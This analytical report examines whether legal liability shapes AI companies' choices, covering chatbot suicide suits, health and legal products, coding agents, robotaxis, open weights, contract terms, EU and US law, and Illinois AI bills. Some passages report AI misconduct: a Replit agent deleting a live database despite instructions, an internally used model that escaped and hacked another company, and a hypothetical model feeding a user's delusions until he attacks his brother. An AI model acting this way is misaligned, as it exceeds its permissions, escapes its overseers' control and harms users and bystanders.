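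The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August. The company acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. It also announced a system for estimating users' ages, so that minors would get a version of ChatGPT that refuses to flirt or to discuss suicide, even in fiction.

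The short gap makes the Raine suit a plausible cause of the parental controls, or at least of their timing. But the death was also national news, and the FTC began its inquiry on 11 September. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to OpenAI about chatbot-related deaths on 5 September. They had unusual power over the company because they could have blocked its planned corporate restructuring. Losing the restructuring would have cost OpenAI far more than losing the Raine case. Neither attorney general opposed the plan, and OpenAI completed it in late October.

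In October 2025 OpenAI said that it would let adults generate erotic content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health and could now relax the rules. Like Character.AI, OpenAI was treating adults and children differently. Separating users by age makes sense for a company worried about liability, since jurors are likely to sympathise most with an injured child, but it also makes sense for a company that simply thinks children need more protection.

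A company that runs a general chatbot cannot withdraw from a dangerous activity as easily as one that runs a companion app. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These people were using the same product as everyone else, so OpenAI could not leave this market and could only change how ChatGPT answered them. It reported that a new version gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations, but OpenAI both set the standard and measured the results.

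Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, including *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which Ramakrishnan lists among the early chatbot cases. Several blamed GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to remove GPT-4o, but it already wanted to stop running the model. It had first tried to retire GPT-4o in early August 2025, before the Raine suit, and had restored it within days because users protested. By 2026, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day.

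The eight state complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe came in October 2026, about a year after OpenAI's main changes for teenagers, so they cannot have caused those changes. They could affect future products differently from a family's lawsuit, because a state can ask a court for penalties and for an order to change the product, and a private settlement with a family does not end the state's case. These suits therefore work partly like regulation, and a company cannot treat them simply as a cost to add to its prices.

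### Health and legal products

Medicine is a good test of whether liability keeps AI companies out of high-risk fields, because bad medical advice can kill. The companies' usage rules give the impression that they have stayed out. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its rules to forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

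Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the rule in OpenAI's terms was not new. The rule governs how customers may use the answers and did not stop ChatGPT from discussing a patient's symptoms. It could help OpenAI argue in court that a user ignored its terms.

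Anthropic also requires that, in high-risk uses including health care and law, a qualified professional review the output and the customer disclose that AI helped produce it. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that these rules apply when the output goes to consumers, not when one business uses the model to serve another. That distinction fits a company worried about injured consumers, who are harder to bind by contract than businesses.

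The products that companies launched in early 2026 show how little these rules kept them out of either field.

| Product | Launched | Built for | Stated limit or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | Consumers | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |
| OpenAI for Healthcare | January 2026 | Hospitals and clinicians | Contract terms to support compliance with patient-privacy law |
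| Claude for Healthcare | January 2026 | Health organisations, with record-linking features for consumers | Professional review required for medical decisions |
| Anthropic's legal plugin | Around the start of February 2026 | Company legal teams | Lawyers should review the output |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, less than five months after the Raine suit. The company said more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health each week. OpenAI was exposed to claims over those answers with or without a dedicated product, so the launch may have added little to its liability. It could even have reduced that liability if access to records made the answers more accurate.

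Medical regulation is at least as good an explanation for the limit on diagnosis as liability is. The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A company that disclaims this purpose has a better chance of avoiding FDA review. OpenAI also left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain out of the initial launch. Europe's strict product liability rules could have contributed to that decision, but so could its laws on privacy and medical devices.

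Disclaimers are a rough measure of how cautious companies have become. In a Stanford-led study, Sonali Sharma and colleagues put medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% to about 1% over that period. A company mainly worried about failure-to-warn claims would have added more disclaimers, since they are easy to add. Companies probably decided that repeated warnings annoyed users, or that their newer models needed them less. They may still have considered liability, because making a model more accurate also reduces it.

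In January 2026, Google removed AI-generated summaries for some searches about liver tests but kept them for many other health searches. A Guardian investigation, which reported that the summaries were misleading, seems to have prompted the change.

Doctronic, a much smaller company, took on more responsibility. In January 2026 Utah allowed its AI system to renew prescriptions for some common medicines, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The company obtained malpractice insurance that covered the system. Doctronic launched the product once a regulator had given permission and an insurer had agreed to share the risk, even though strict liability might be expected to prevent this kind of product. But renewing a prescription is a narrow task, so the insurer could estimate its losses more easily than for a general chatbot.

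Companies have been slower to offer dedicated legal products to the public. Harvey, a legal AI start-up, sells to law firms and company legal departments, and Anthropic also built its legal plugin for lawyers. These customers can catch mistakes and have a duty to their clients to do so. They can also pay much more than someone contesting a parking ticket, so companies would make the same choice for commercial reasons alone.

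Licensing law has been a more visible obstacle than tort law to AI products that offer consumers legal help. In January 2023 DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court after state bar officials warned its founder that he could face prosecution. The FTC later took action against the company for claiming, without evidence, that its service could match a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000. ChatGPT and its rivals still answer consumers' legal questions, so these rules have affected what companies advertise more than which questions their models answer.

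The evidence in both fields therefore contradicts the strong claim that labs avoid high-liability work. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that liability encourages companies to put a doctor or lawyer between the model and the person who could be hurt. But this effect is hard to separate from those of licensing, medical regulation and the greater spending power of professional customers.

### Coding tools

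By contrast, failures of coding tools mostly cause financial losses, which the seller's contract can limit. In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to make changes. The customer recovered his data, and Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced that the product would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. The threat of losing customers can therefore produce the same kind of safeguard that a lawsuit might.

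Demand explains most of AI companies' heavy investment in coding, although a preference for projects with low liability would lead to the same investment. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. The companion app Character.AI had annualised revenue of about $64 million in its best month. A company would choose the coding tool on those figures even if it could never be sued over either product.

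Coding models can expose companies to liability for physical or widespread harm, because the skills that let a model repair software can also help someone attack it. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, and said it was concerned that attackers could misuse the model. A company afraid of lawsuits might have made the same decision, because contracts with customers do not bind the victims of a cyberattack.

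To separate the effect of liability from that of demand, a researcher would need to compare AI projects with similar earning potential but different legal risks. One approach would be to count AI patents or new products before and after states changed their malpractice rules, as Galasso and Luo did for medical instruments. Comparing the growth of coding tools and companion apps cannot separate the two effects, because these products differ in almost everything that matters to an investor.

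### Driverless cars

Driverless cars can kill passengers and bystanders, and there may be no human driver to share the blame. Some companies have still publicly accepted liability. Volvo said in 2015 that it would take full responsibility for accidents while its cars were driving themselves. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car on certain motorways and lets the driver look away from the road.

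Waymo, a sister company of Google, went further by running taxis with nobody at the wheel. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of them from Waymo, found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles of its driving, 92% fewer than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Even if each claim had cost $1 million, a hypothetical and fairly high figure, the total would have been about 8 cents a mile, a small part of a taxi fare. Waymo had a commercial interest in the result, and two claims are too few to show how often rare disasters happen. Still, the findings help explain why a company with a safe system might accept liability and keep expanding.

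General Motors (GM) left the robotaxi business in December 2024, when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by then. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco had struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, roughly a tenth of 1% of what GM spent on Cruise.

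The lost permits and the cost of expansion mattered much more than the settlement. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. When GM withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Mercedes decided in early 2026 to leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, which reports attributed to weak demand and high costs.

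In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver had been using its Autopilot system. Tesla appealed and kept selling driver assistance, while still telling owners that they were responsible for watching the road. It had also started a robotaxi service in Texas that June. Tesla apparently expected automated driving to earn enough profit to outweigh even an award of that size.

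Liability is easier to estimate for driverless cars than for most AI products. Car makers and insurers have decades of crash data, most crashes injure only a few people, and a court can compare the system with a human driver. An insurer can therefore estimate what another million miles will cost. It would struggle to do the same for another million chatbot conversations with distressed teenagers, because nobody has comparable data on how often such conversations end in injury or how often a human in the chatbot's place would have prevented it.

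## Whether liability favours API access and open weights

A developer can reduce its liability exposure without giving up a risky use by letting someone else offer the product. Instead of running its own health chatbot, it can sell API access to a health start-up or publish the weights and let anyone build one. The developer gets some protection from contracts if it sells API access, and some from legal exemptions and the difficulty of tracing harm if it publishes the weights. But revenue and competition explain companies' choices between the two better than liability does.

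### Whom a victim can sue

Suppose again that a woman with epilepsy dies after a chatbot tells her to come off her medicine too quickly. Under American law, her family's options depend on how the developer made the model available. The last row covers people harmed by an unreleased model.

| How people use the model | Whom the victim's side can sue | Likely legal grounds | Control the developer keeps |
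|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own consumer product | The developer | Negligence, and product liability if the court treats the chatbot as a product | It can monitor conversations, change the model and block users |
| API | The company that built the chatbot, and possibly the developer | The same, but product liability for the developer may require a defective model or a large part in building the chatbot | It can monitor use, change the model and cut off the company, but knows less about the user |
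| Open weights | Whoever offered the chatbot, and possibly the developer | Negligence, and product liability if the release was commercial | Almost none over copies that people have downloaded |
| Internal use only | The developer | Negligence | Full control, unless someone steals the model or it escapes |

A model that a developer keeps for its own use can still hurt outsiders. Ramakrishnan imagines an unreleased model that posts on message boards to sell its developer's other chatbots. The model agrees with a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Ramakrishnan also notes that a model in internal use has already escaped and hacked into another company.

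### The terms for business customers

OpenAI supplies its services to businesses "as is", under an agreement that appears to date from May 2025. OpenAI promises that the services will work broadly as documented, but not that the model's answers will be accurate, and it makes the customer responsible for checking them. Neither side can normally recover lost profits or other indirect losses. Damages generally cannot exceed what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, unless the company at fault was grossly negligent or acted wilfully.

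The customer also indemnifies OpenAI against outsiders' claims over the customer's application, and the cap does not apply to this indemnity. Suppose a health start-up has paid OpenAI $300,000 over the past year and a patient's family wins $5 million. If the family collects from OpenAI, OpenAI can ask the start-up for the whole $5 million. If the family collects from the start-up, the start-up can recover at most $300,000 from OpenAI, unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The indemnity is worth little if the start-up has no assets. Many American courts also require very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence.

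Anthropic's terms are similar. *Limitation of Liability Cap*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes the same twelve-month limit and a bar on claims for lost profits or lost data. The details of such terms change, and ConductAtlas records that OpenAI amended its indemnity clause in May 2026.

Meta sought similar protection when it released the weights of its Llama 3 models. The licence provides the models as is, excludes liability for indirect losses and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the models. Meta would struggle to collect from thousands of individual users, so the indemnity matters mainly when the user is an established company.

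Developers treat copyright differently. OpenAI promises to cover business customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, without applying the cap. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude customers who turned off its filters, should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or altered the output or combined it with other companies' products. That last exclusion could affect many companies that build the output into their own products.

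Anthropic also pays for such lawsuits if the customer followed its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. A similar xAI clause is the customer's only remedy for an infringement claim, according to an excerpt on ConductAtlas. Other companies, including IBM and Google, offer this protection too, but users of free versions generally do not get it, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party, offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*.

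Developers are probably more willing to cover copyright claims than injury claims because they choose the training data and can filter out copied text. The risk of injury depends much more on what the customer does with the model. A copyright indemnity also helps developers sell to cautious businesses.

These clauses are too common to show that developers chose APIs because they feared lawsuits over AI. ConductAtlas counts liability caps in the terms of 285 of 352 platforms and intellectual property indemnities in 228. Most software companies that sell to businesses would probably have written much the same contract.

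### Why these terms do not bind an injured stranger

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement between Anthropic and its customer. If the customer sells software to a clinic and the software's advice injures a patient, the patient can sue Anthropic for negligence because she never agreed to the terms. If she wins, the terms affect only which company bears the loss.

Someone who uses ChatGPT directly has accepted OpenAI's consumer terms, which may affect where she can bring a claim and what she can recover. Those terms do not bind third parties, such as a man attacked by his brother after the brother had a long conversation with the chatbot.

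The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) prevents companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability under it to an injured person, even one who accepted the contract's terms. A company that has paid the victim may still try to recover the money from others in the supply chain. API contracts therefore protect a developer well against its customers' financial losses, but they protect it against injury claims only as far as those customers can pay.

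### Agents sold under another company's brand

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a medicine adviser on a developer's model and sells it in Germany under the chain's own name. The chain counts as the manufacturer under the directive because its name is on the adviser. If a defect in the model made the adviser defective, the developer could be liable too, and the victim could claim full compensation from either company.

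The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the adviser's design, for example because the chain told the model never to suggest seeing a doctor. The directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it. That could include a company that trains a model further for a more dangerous purpose.

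If a company sells a product built on a developer's model under its own brand, the victim can thus sue that company, and the developer remains liable too. The directive treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, so European courts will not have to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, as the court in Garcia did. They have yet to apply the new rules, which, according to a summary from the European Parliament's Legislative Observatory, cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

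The directive will not help someone whose agent loses money. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear the resulting losses. The warning concerns agents from other companies, not ones the bank sells. *You don’t want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts for security reasons. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

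Developers place the same losses on the user. OpenAI makes users responsible for its agents' actions, including any transactions the agents make for them. If an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person, both the bank and the developer may have disclaimed the loss. American law protects bank customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not when they gave their login details to the person who made the transfer. Courts have not settled whether to treat an AI agent like such a person.

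The German bank Scalable Capital instead limited what agents can do. According to Hong, its customers can place trades through AI assistants but must approve each one, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

### The European exemption for open-source software

The European Union's directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that trains a small medical model and posts it online for anyone to use would normally be exempt. It would lose the exemption if it charged for the model, or if it required users' personal data and used that data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

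Suppose a medical software company builds the university's model into an app it sells to patients, and a flaw in the model injures one of them. The company is liable for the flaw as if it had made the model itself. The patient cannot claim against the university under the directive, because the university never placed the model on the market.

The exemption therefore makes open release safer for a non-commercial developer and riskier for the company that uses the model. If the company had paid for an API instead, the patient could also have claimed from the API's developer, and the company might have received a copyright indemnity. That gives a cautious company some reason to prefer the API, though less if the contract requires the company to reimburse the developer for whatever it owes the patient.

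Large AI companies that publish weights may not qualify for the exemption. Posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, but a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. If it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, a court could decide that the release was commercial.

Those companies' licences could also disqualify them from the exemption. Under the directive, open-source software has openly shared source code, and anyone is free to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Developers who publish weights often keep their training data and much of their code secret. Until a court decides whether such models count as open source, their developers would be unwise to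 rely on the exemption.

### Gaps in American product liability

American law has a partly similar effect, but for a different reason. Its product liability rules apply only to those who sell or commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan finds that this leaves out much of what AI developers do. Product liability almost certainly does not apply to a developer that publishes weights without a commercial motive. Whether it applies is less clear when the developer publishes them to promote its other products, because the rules can cover free goods given out to encourage sales.

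Private access creates a similar gap. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release and gives a copy to an outside organisation for testing. One of the tester's employees steals the model and uses it to hurt people. The developer has sold nothing, so the victims must prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by failing to vet the tester properly. Victims must also prove carelessness if one of the developer's own employees steals the weights, or if an unreleased AI sales agent provokes an attack.

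Courts could stretch product liability to cover these cases, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so if publishing weights without a commercial motive counted as distribution, a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could be liable too.

Developers can still be sued for negligence in all the cases that fall into these gaps. But the family of someone harmed by a freely published model may have to prove carelessness, while a family suing over a paid app would only have to prove a defect. Proving a design defect often comes close to proving carelessness, so publishing a model freely probably gives its developer only a modest advantage.

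European law covers more internal use. The directive treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer, and it covers products from their first commercial use in the EU, even if nobody ever sells them. A company that used an unreleased AI sales agent on customers in France could therefore be liable even if it had not been careless. If its researchers used the model only in California, the directive would probably not apply.

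The difficulty of tracing harm may favour open weights more than any of these exemptions. If a criminal uses an AI model through an API in a cyberattack, the provider's records can show which model he used, but a copy on his own computer may leave no evidence. Suppose releasing a model through an API causes expected harm of $10 million, and victims can trace 80% of it to the model. A strictly liable developer expects to pay $8 million. If publishing the weights causes twice the expected harm, $20 million, but victims can trace only 20% of it, the developer expects to pay half as much, $4 million.

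Ramakrishnan argues that negligence weakens this incentive, because a jury may find the riskier release careless. If it found the API release careful and the open release careless, the developer in the example would owe nothing for the first and $4 million for the second. Courts also often accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless, which would raise the $4 million figure.

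His argument depends on what juries think of open release. A developer could reply that publishing weights lets outside researchers study the model and gives customers an alternative to a few large companies. If the jury agreed that these benefits justified the risk, the developer would owe nothing in either case.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes weights cannot recall, monitor or repair the copies people download. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards through further training, and users may discover dangerous abilities that the developer's tests missed.

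A developer that hosts its model can do much more to control how people use it than one that releases the weights. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. OpenAI has people verify their identity before they use its models for potentially high-risk cybersecurity work. Neither company could enforce these arrangements on users who had downloaded the weights.

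This loss of control can increase liability as well as harm. Suppose a fault in a companion model causes one serious injury a week. A developer that hosts the model and fixes the fault after a month faces about four claims. If it had published the weights instead, it could release a corrected version, but a quarter of users might keep using the old one. Injuries would then continue at about one a month, possibly for years, and plaintiffs could argue that the developer knew from the start that it could never withdraw the model.

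Hosting a model makes harm easier to prevent, but the control it gives the developer can also create liability. Under the European Union's directive, a developer that hosts its model remains liable for defects that arise after the sale, because it can still update the model. A developer that published the weights could instead argue that someone else caused the defect by altering the model, or that the user never installed the corrected version.

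### Revenue, secrecy, competition and ideology

When OpenAI launched its first API in 2020, it gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. It wanted revenue to pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and it could respond more easily to misuse if it kept control. A company worried about lawsuits would also want to prevent misuse, but OpenAI had shown the same concern in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and nobody had yet sued over a chatbot's role in a death. In 2023 it kept the technical details of GPT-4 secret, citing both competition and safety.

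Meta faced the same American tort law as OpenAI but made the opposite choice. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on competitors' closed systems. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gave up little revenue by publishing Llama, whereas OpenAI would have been giving away its main product. This difference in revenue can explain why the companies chose differently, which a liability rule that applied to both cannot do. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because more capable AI raised new safety concerns.

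In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, less than three months after the Garcia ruling had made the legal risk to chatbot developers more visible. Competition is a more likely reason for the release than liability. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published a strong model in January, and Sam Altman had said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Altman postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once published. Legal risk could also have justified the delay, but Altman presented it as a matter of safety.

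Ideology also has some influence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open source as more cultural than commercial, though he also said it helps attract talented staff. A Chinese company may also worry less about American damages, because a victim would struggle to enforce an American judgment in China.

Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. Concern about liability could explain this choice, but so could concern about revenue alone, because the most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most profitable.

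Liability is more likely to influence decisions that cost a developer little revenue, such as which customers get access, what terms they sign and which countries a licence covers. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it did not license the versions that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and the main dispute was over training on personal data. The decision shows that law can affect where a company publishes weights, but it is not evidence about tort law.

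The new directive will allow a better test of liability's effect, because its exemption treats commercial and non-commercial developers differently. If companies start to exclude Europe from their open licences after 9 December 2026 but universities and non-profits do not, liability will be a more convincing explanation for the exclusions.

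## What companies say in surveys and ask of legislatures

Because a company's conduct seldom reveals its motives, researchers have also asked executives directly whether fear of lawsuits affects what they sell. Their answers are good evidence of what companies expect and worry about, but weaker evidence of what companies do, because answering takes little effort and an executive who wants lower damages has reason to exaggerate in a survey that legislators may read. Lobbying takes more effort and shows which legal protections companies want, but a company that wins them might go on building the same products.

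### American executives in the 1980s

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, published two surveys in the late 1980s that seemed to contradict each other. In the first, from 1987, risk managers at 232 large American companies described how product liability had affected their business. About two-thirds said it accounted for 1% or less of the price of their products, and few reported much effect on sales or market share. The clearest effect they described was safer products with better instructions.

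A year later the Conference Board published a survey of about 500 chief executives. In it, 47% said liability had led their companies to discontinue product lines, 39% said it had led them to decide against launching new products, and 25% said it had led them to stop some product research.

Both sets of answers could be accurate. A company that sells 500 products and drops one has discontinued a product line, but its risk manager would still say liability hardly affected revenue. Risk managers handle claims and buy insurance, so they know what liability costs, while chief executives are more likely to remember a product the company abandoned before it could hurt anyone. But chief executives also speak for their companies in politics, and Congress was debating limits on product liability at the time.

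The 47% figure is a poor measure of lost innovation because it counts a company that dropped one minor product the same as one that left a whole market. It also includes companies that were right to drop dangerous products.

### Businesses that buy AI

More recent surveys have mostly covered AI's customers. In early 2020 the polling company Ipsos interviewed managers at 9,640 European businesses for the European Commission and asked about obstacles to using AI. Of these businesses, 57% named the difficulty of hiring people with the right skills, 52% named the cost of adopting the technology, and about a third named liability for damage. Among businesses that planned to adopt AI but had not yet, 43% named liability, more than any other obstacle outside the company's control.

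The Commission cited the 43% figure in 2022 when it proposed rules to make it easier for injured people to sue over AI. Many of the businesses may have been worried about not knowing who would have to pay, rather than about being sued. A factory that buys an AI system might welcome a rule that makes the system's developer liable, even if the developer would oppose it. The same survey answer can therefore support either more or less liability for developers. The businesses were also still planning to adopt AI, so liability had at most delayed them.

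In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, more than 90% of about 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries wanted cover for risks from generative AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it, or at least $10,000 more for a business that pays $100,000 a year. The amount suggests that businesses would like to insure the risk but would be unlikely to give up AI because of it. However, buyers may not pay as much as they say they would, and the risks in question included cyberattacks and breakdowns as well as lawsuits.

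None of these surveys asked AI developers which projects they had dropped. The best evidence of the developers' own views comes from the laws they support and oppose.

### What an endorsement is worth

A company that spends money to change a law must expect the change to be worth at least that much to it, after allowing for the odds of success. If a developer spent $200,000 to raise a liability shield's chance of passing by two percentage points, the shield must have been worth at least $10 million to it. A public endorsement costs almost nothing, so it shows only that the company prefers the bill to the alternative it expects, or wants people to think it does.

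A company has less to lose by endorsing a bill when it already does what the bill would require. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1119, a child-safety bill that would require chatbot companies to determine users' ages, give parents controls and undergo independent audits. OpenAI noted that it already applied protections for teenagers automatically through ChatGPT for Teens. Complying with the law would therefore cost OpenAI less than it would cost a competitor with no such protections.

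A shield against lawsuits is more revealing, because it benefits a developer directly and looks bad to the public.

### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or with computing that cost over $100 million.

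The harm had to come about because the model either caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To earn the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and, at release, publish a report on its risk assessments. It could remove trade secrets from both documents, and could skip both if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting certain EU safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

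The developer would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill would have excused ordinary carelessness, but only in the largest disasters. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack, a careless developer could have been liable for all of the damage if it came to $900 million, but for none of it if it came to $1 billion.

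The bill would not have affected suits over suicides or medical advice, which involve far fewer victims. It concerned models that could help someone make a pathogen or could attack computer networks on their own, and it would have weakened the financial case for testing them longer or restricting who could use them. A developer could also have published a model's weights, giving up control of the model, and still qualified for the same protection, because the protocol had to describe monitoring only to the extent that the developer deployed the model itself.

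Illinois's liability shield alone would have saved a developer little money. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, and the developer could pay for the damage in full. Its expected liability is $50 million a year. Illinois has about 4% of America's population, so if the shield covered only Illinois residents' claims, the developer would save about $2 million a year. The shield was probably more valuable to developers as a model for federal law.

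### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported the bill in the spring. Its spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and the company said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Such a patchwork is a real burden for a company that sells one model everywhere, but a uniform rule could equally well hold developers liable.

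Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller disasters and for recklessness. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual test for highly dangerous activities, where a company's state of mind typically does not matter. Weil thought the bill required very little of developers in exchange for near-total protection from liability for extreme events.

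Anthropic preferred SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large developers and chatbot companies to publish and follow plans for reducing the risk that their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and to report children's deaths and injuries to the attorney general within 15 days. Only the attorney general could have gone to court over a violation. Munis writes that the bill would make developers liable if their models caused these harms, but it contains no such rule.

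Anthropic was therefore defending the liability that developers already had, and the bill it preferred, SB 3261, would not have added to it. The bill could still have changed what developers did, because it would have barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, even if they kept the model for their own use. The bill might also have helped some plaintiffs, because published risk assessments can show what a developer knew about a danger before someone was hurt.

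Neither bill had left committee by mid-May, when the legislature was close to approving a third one, SB 315. The table compares them.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None required | Every year | Every year, from 2028 |
| Effect on victims' claims | No claim for critical harm without intent or recklessness | No change | No new right to sue |
| Enforcement | Developer loses the shield | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer | Attorney general and the state's emergency management agency |
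| Last known status | Returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 | In committee on 15 May 2026 | Signed in July 2026 |

OpenAI first supported SB 3444, but the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote on the bill before the Senate sent it back. Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which had a committee deadline of 22 May. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) showed no votes on that bill a week before the deadline. SB 315 passed in May, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that both companies had endorsed it.

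OpenAI had by then disavowed SB 3444's liability shield, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes. OpenAI's legal risks had hardly changed in a month, so politics better explains the reversal. Experts had already told Munis that the shield was unlikely to pass, and defending it was making OpenAI look bad. The company may still value such protection as much as it did in April.

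Both developers accepted SB 315's audits, but the industry was divided. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for the trade association NetChoice that the audit requirement was impossible to meet on an unrealistic timetable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the rest of the law closely follows those of California and New York, so it required little more of the largest developers. A developer can also budget for an audit much more easily than for a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

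Fernandez welcomed SB 315, saying that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever", according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*. But the state enforces the law, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that victims have no right to sue under it. OpenAI and Anthropic thus ended up supporting the same kind of accountability, which leaves their exposure to victims' claims roughly unchanged.

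### Proposals to make suing easier

In October 2026 Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. The bill, still a draft on 7 October, would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan had earlier worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on a broader federal bill, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised in June while doubting its chances.

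The draft addresses a gap in developers' contracts, which cannot bind a stranger whom an agent harms. If strangers could sue more easily, developers would have more reason to restrict what their agents can do without approval, such as logging into other companies' systems or sending money. Even selling coding agents could become riskier. The effect would be much smaller if courts still applied the economic loss rule, because an agent that wipes a stranger's database usually causes only financial harm.

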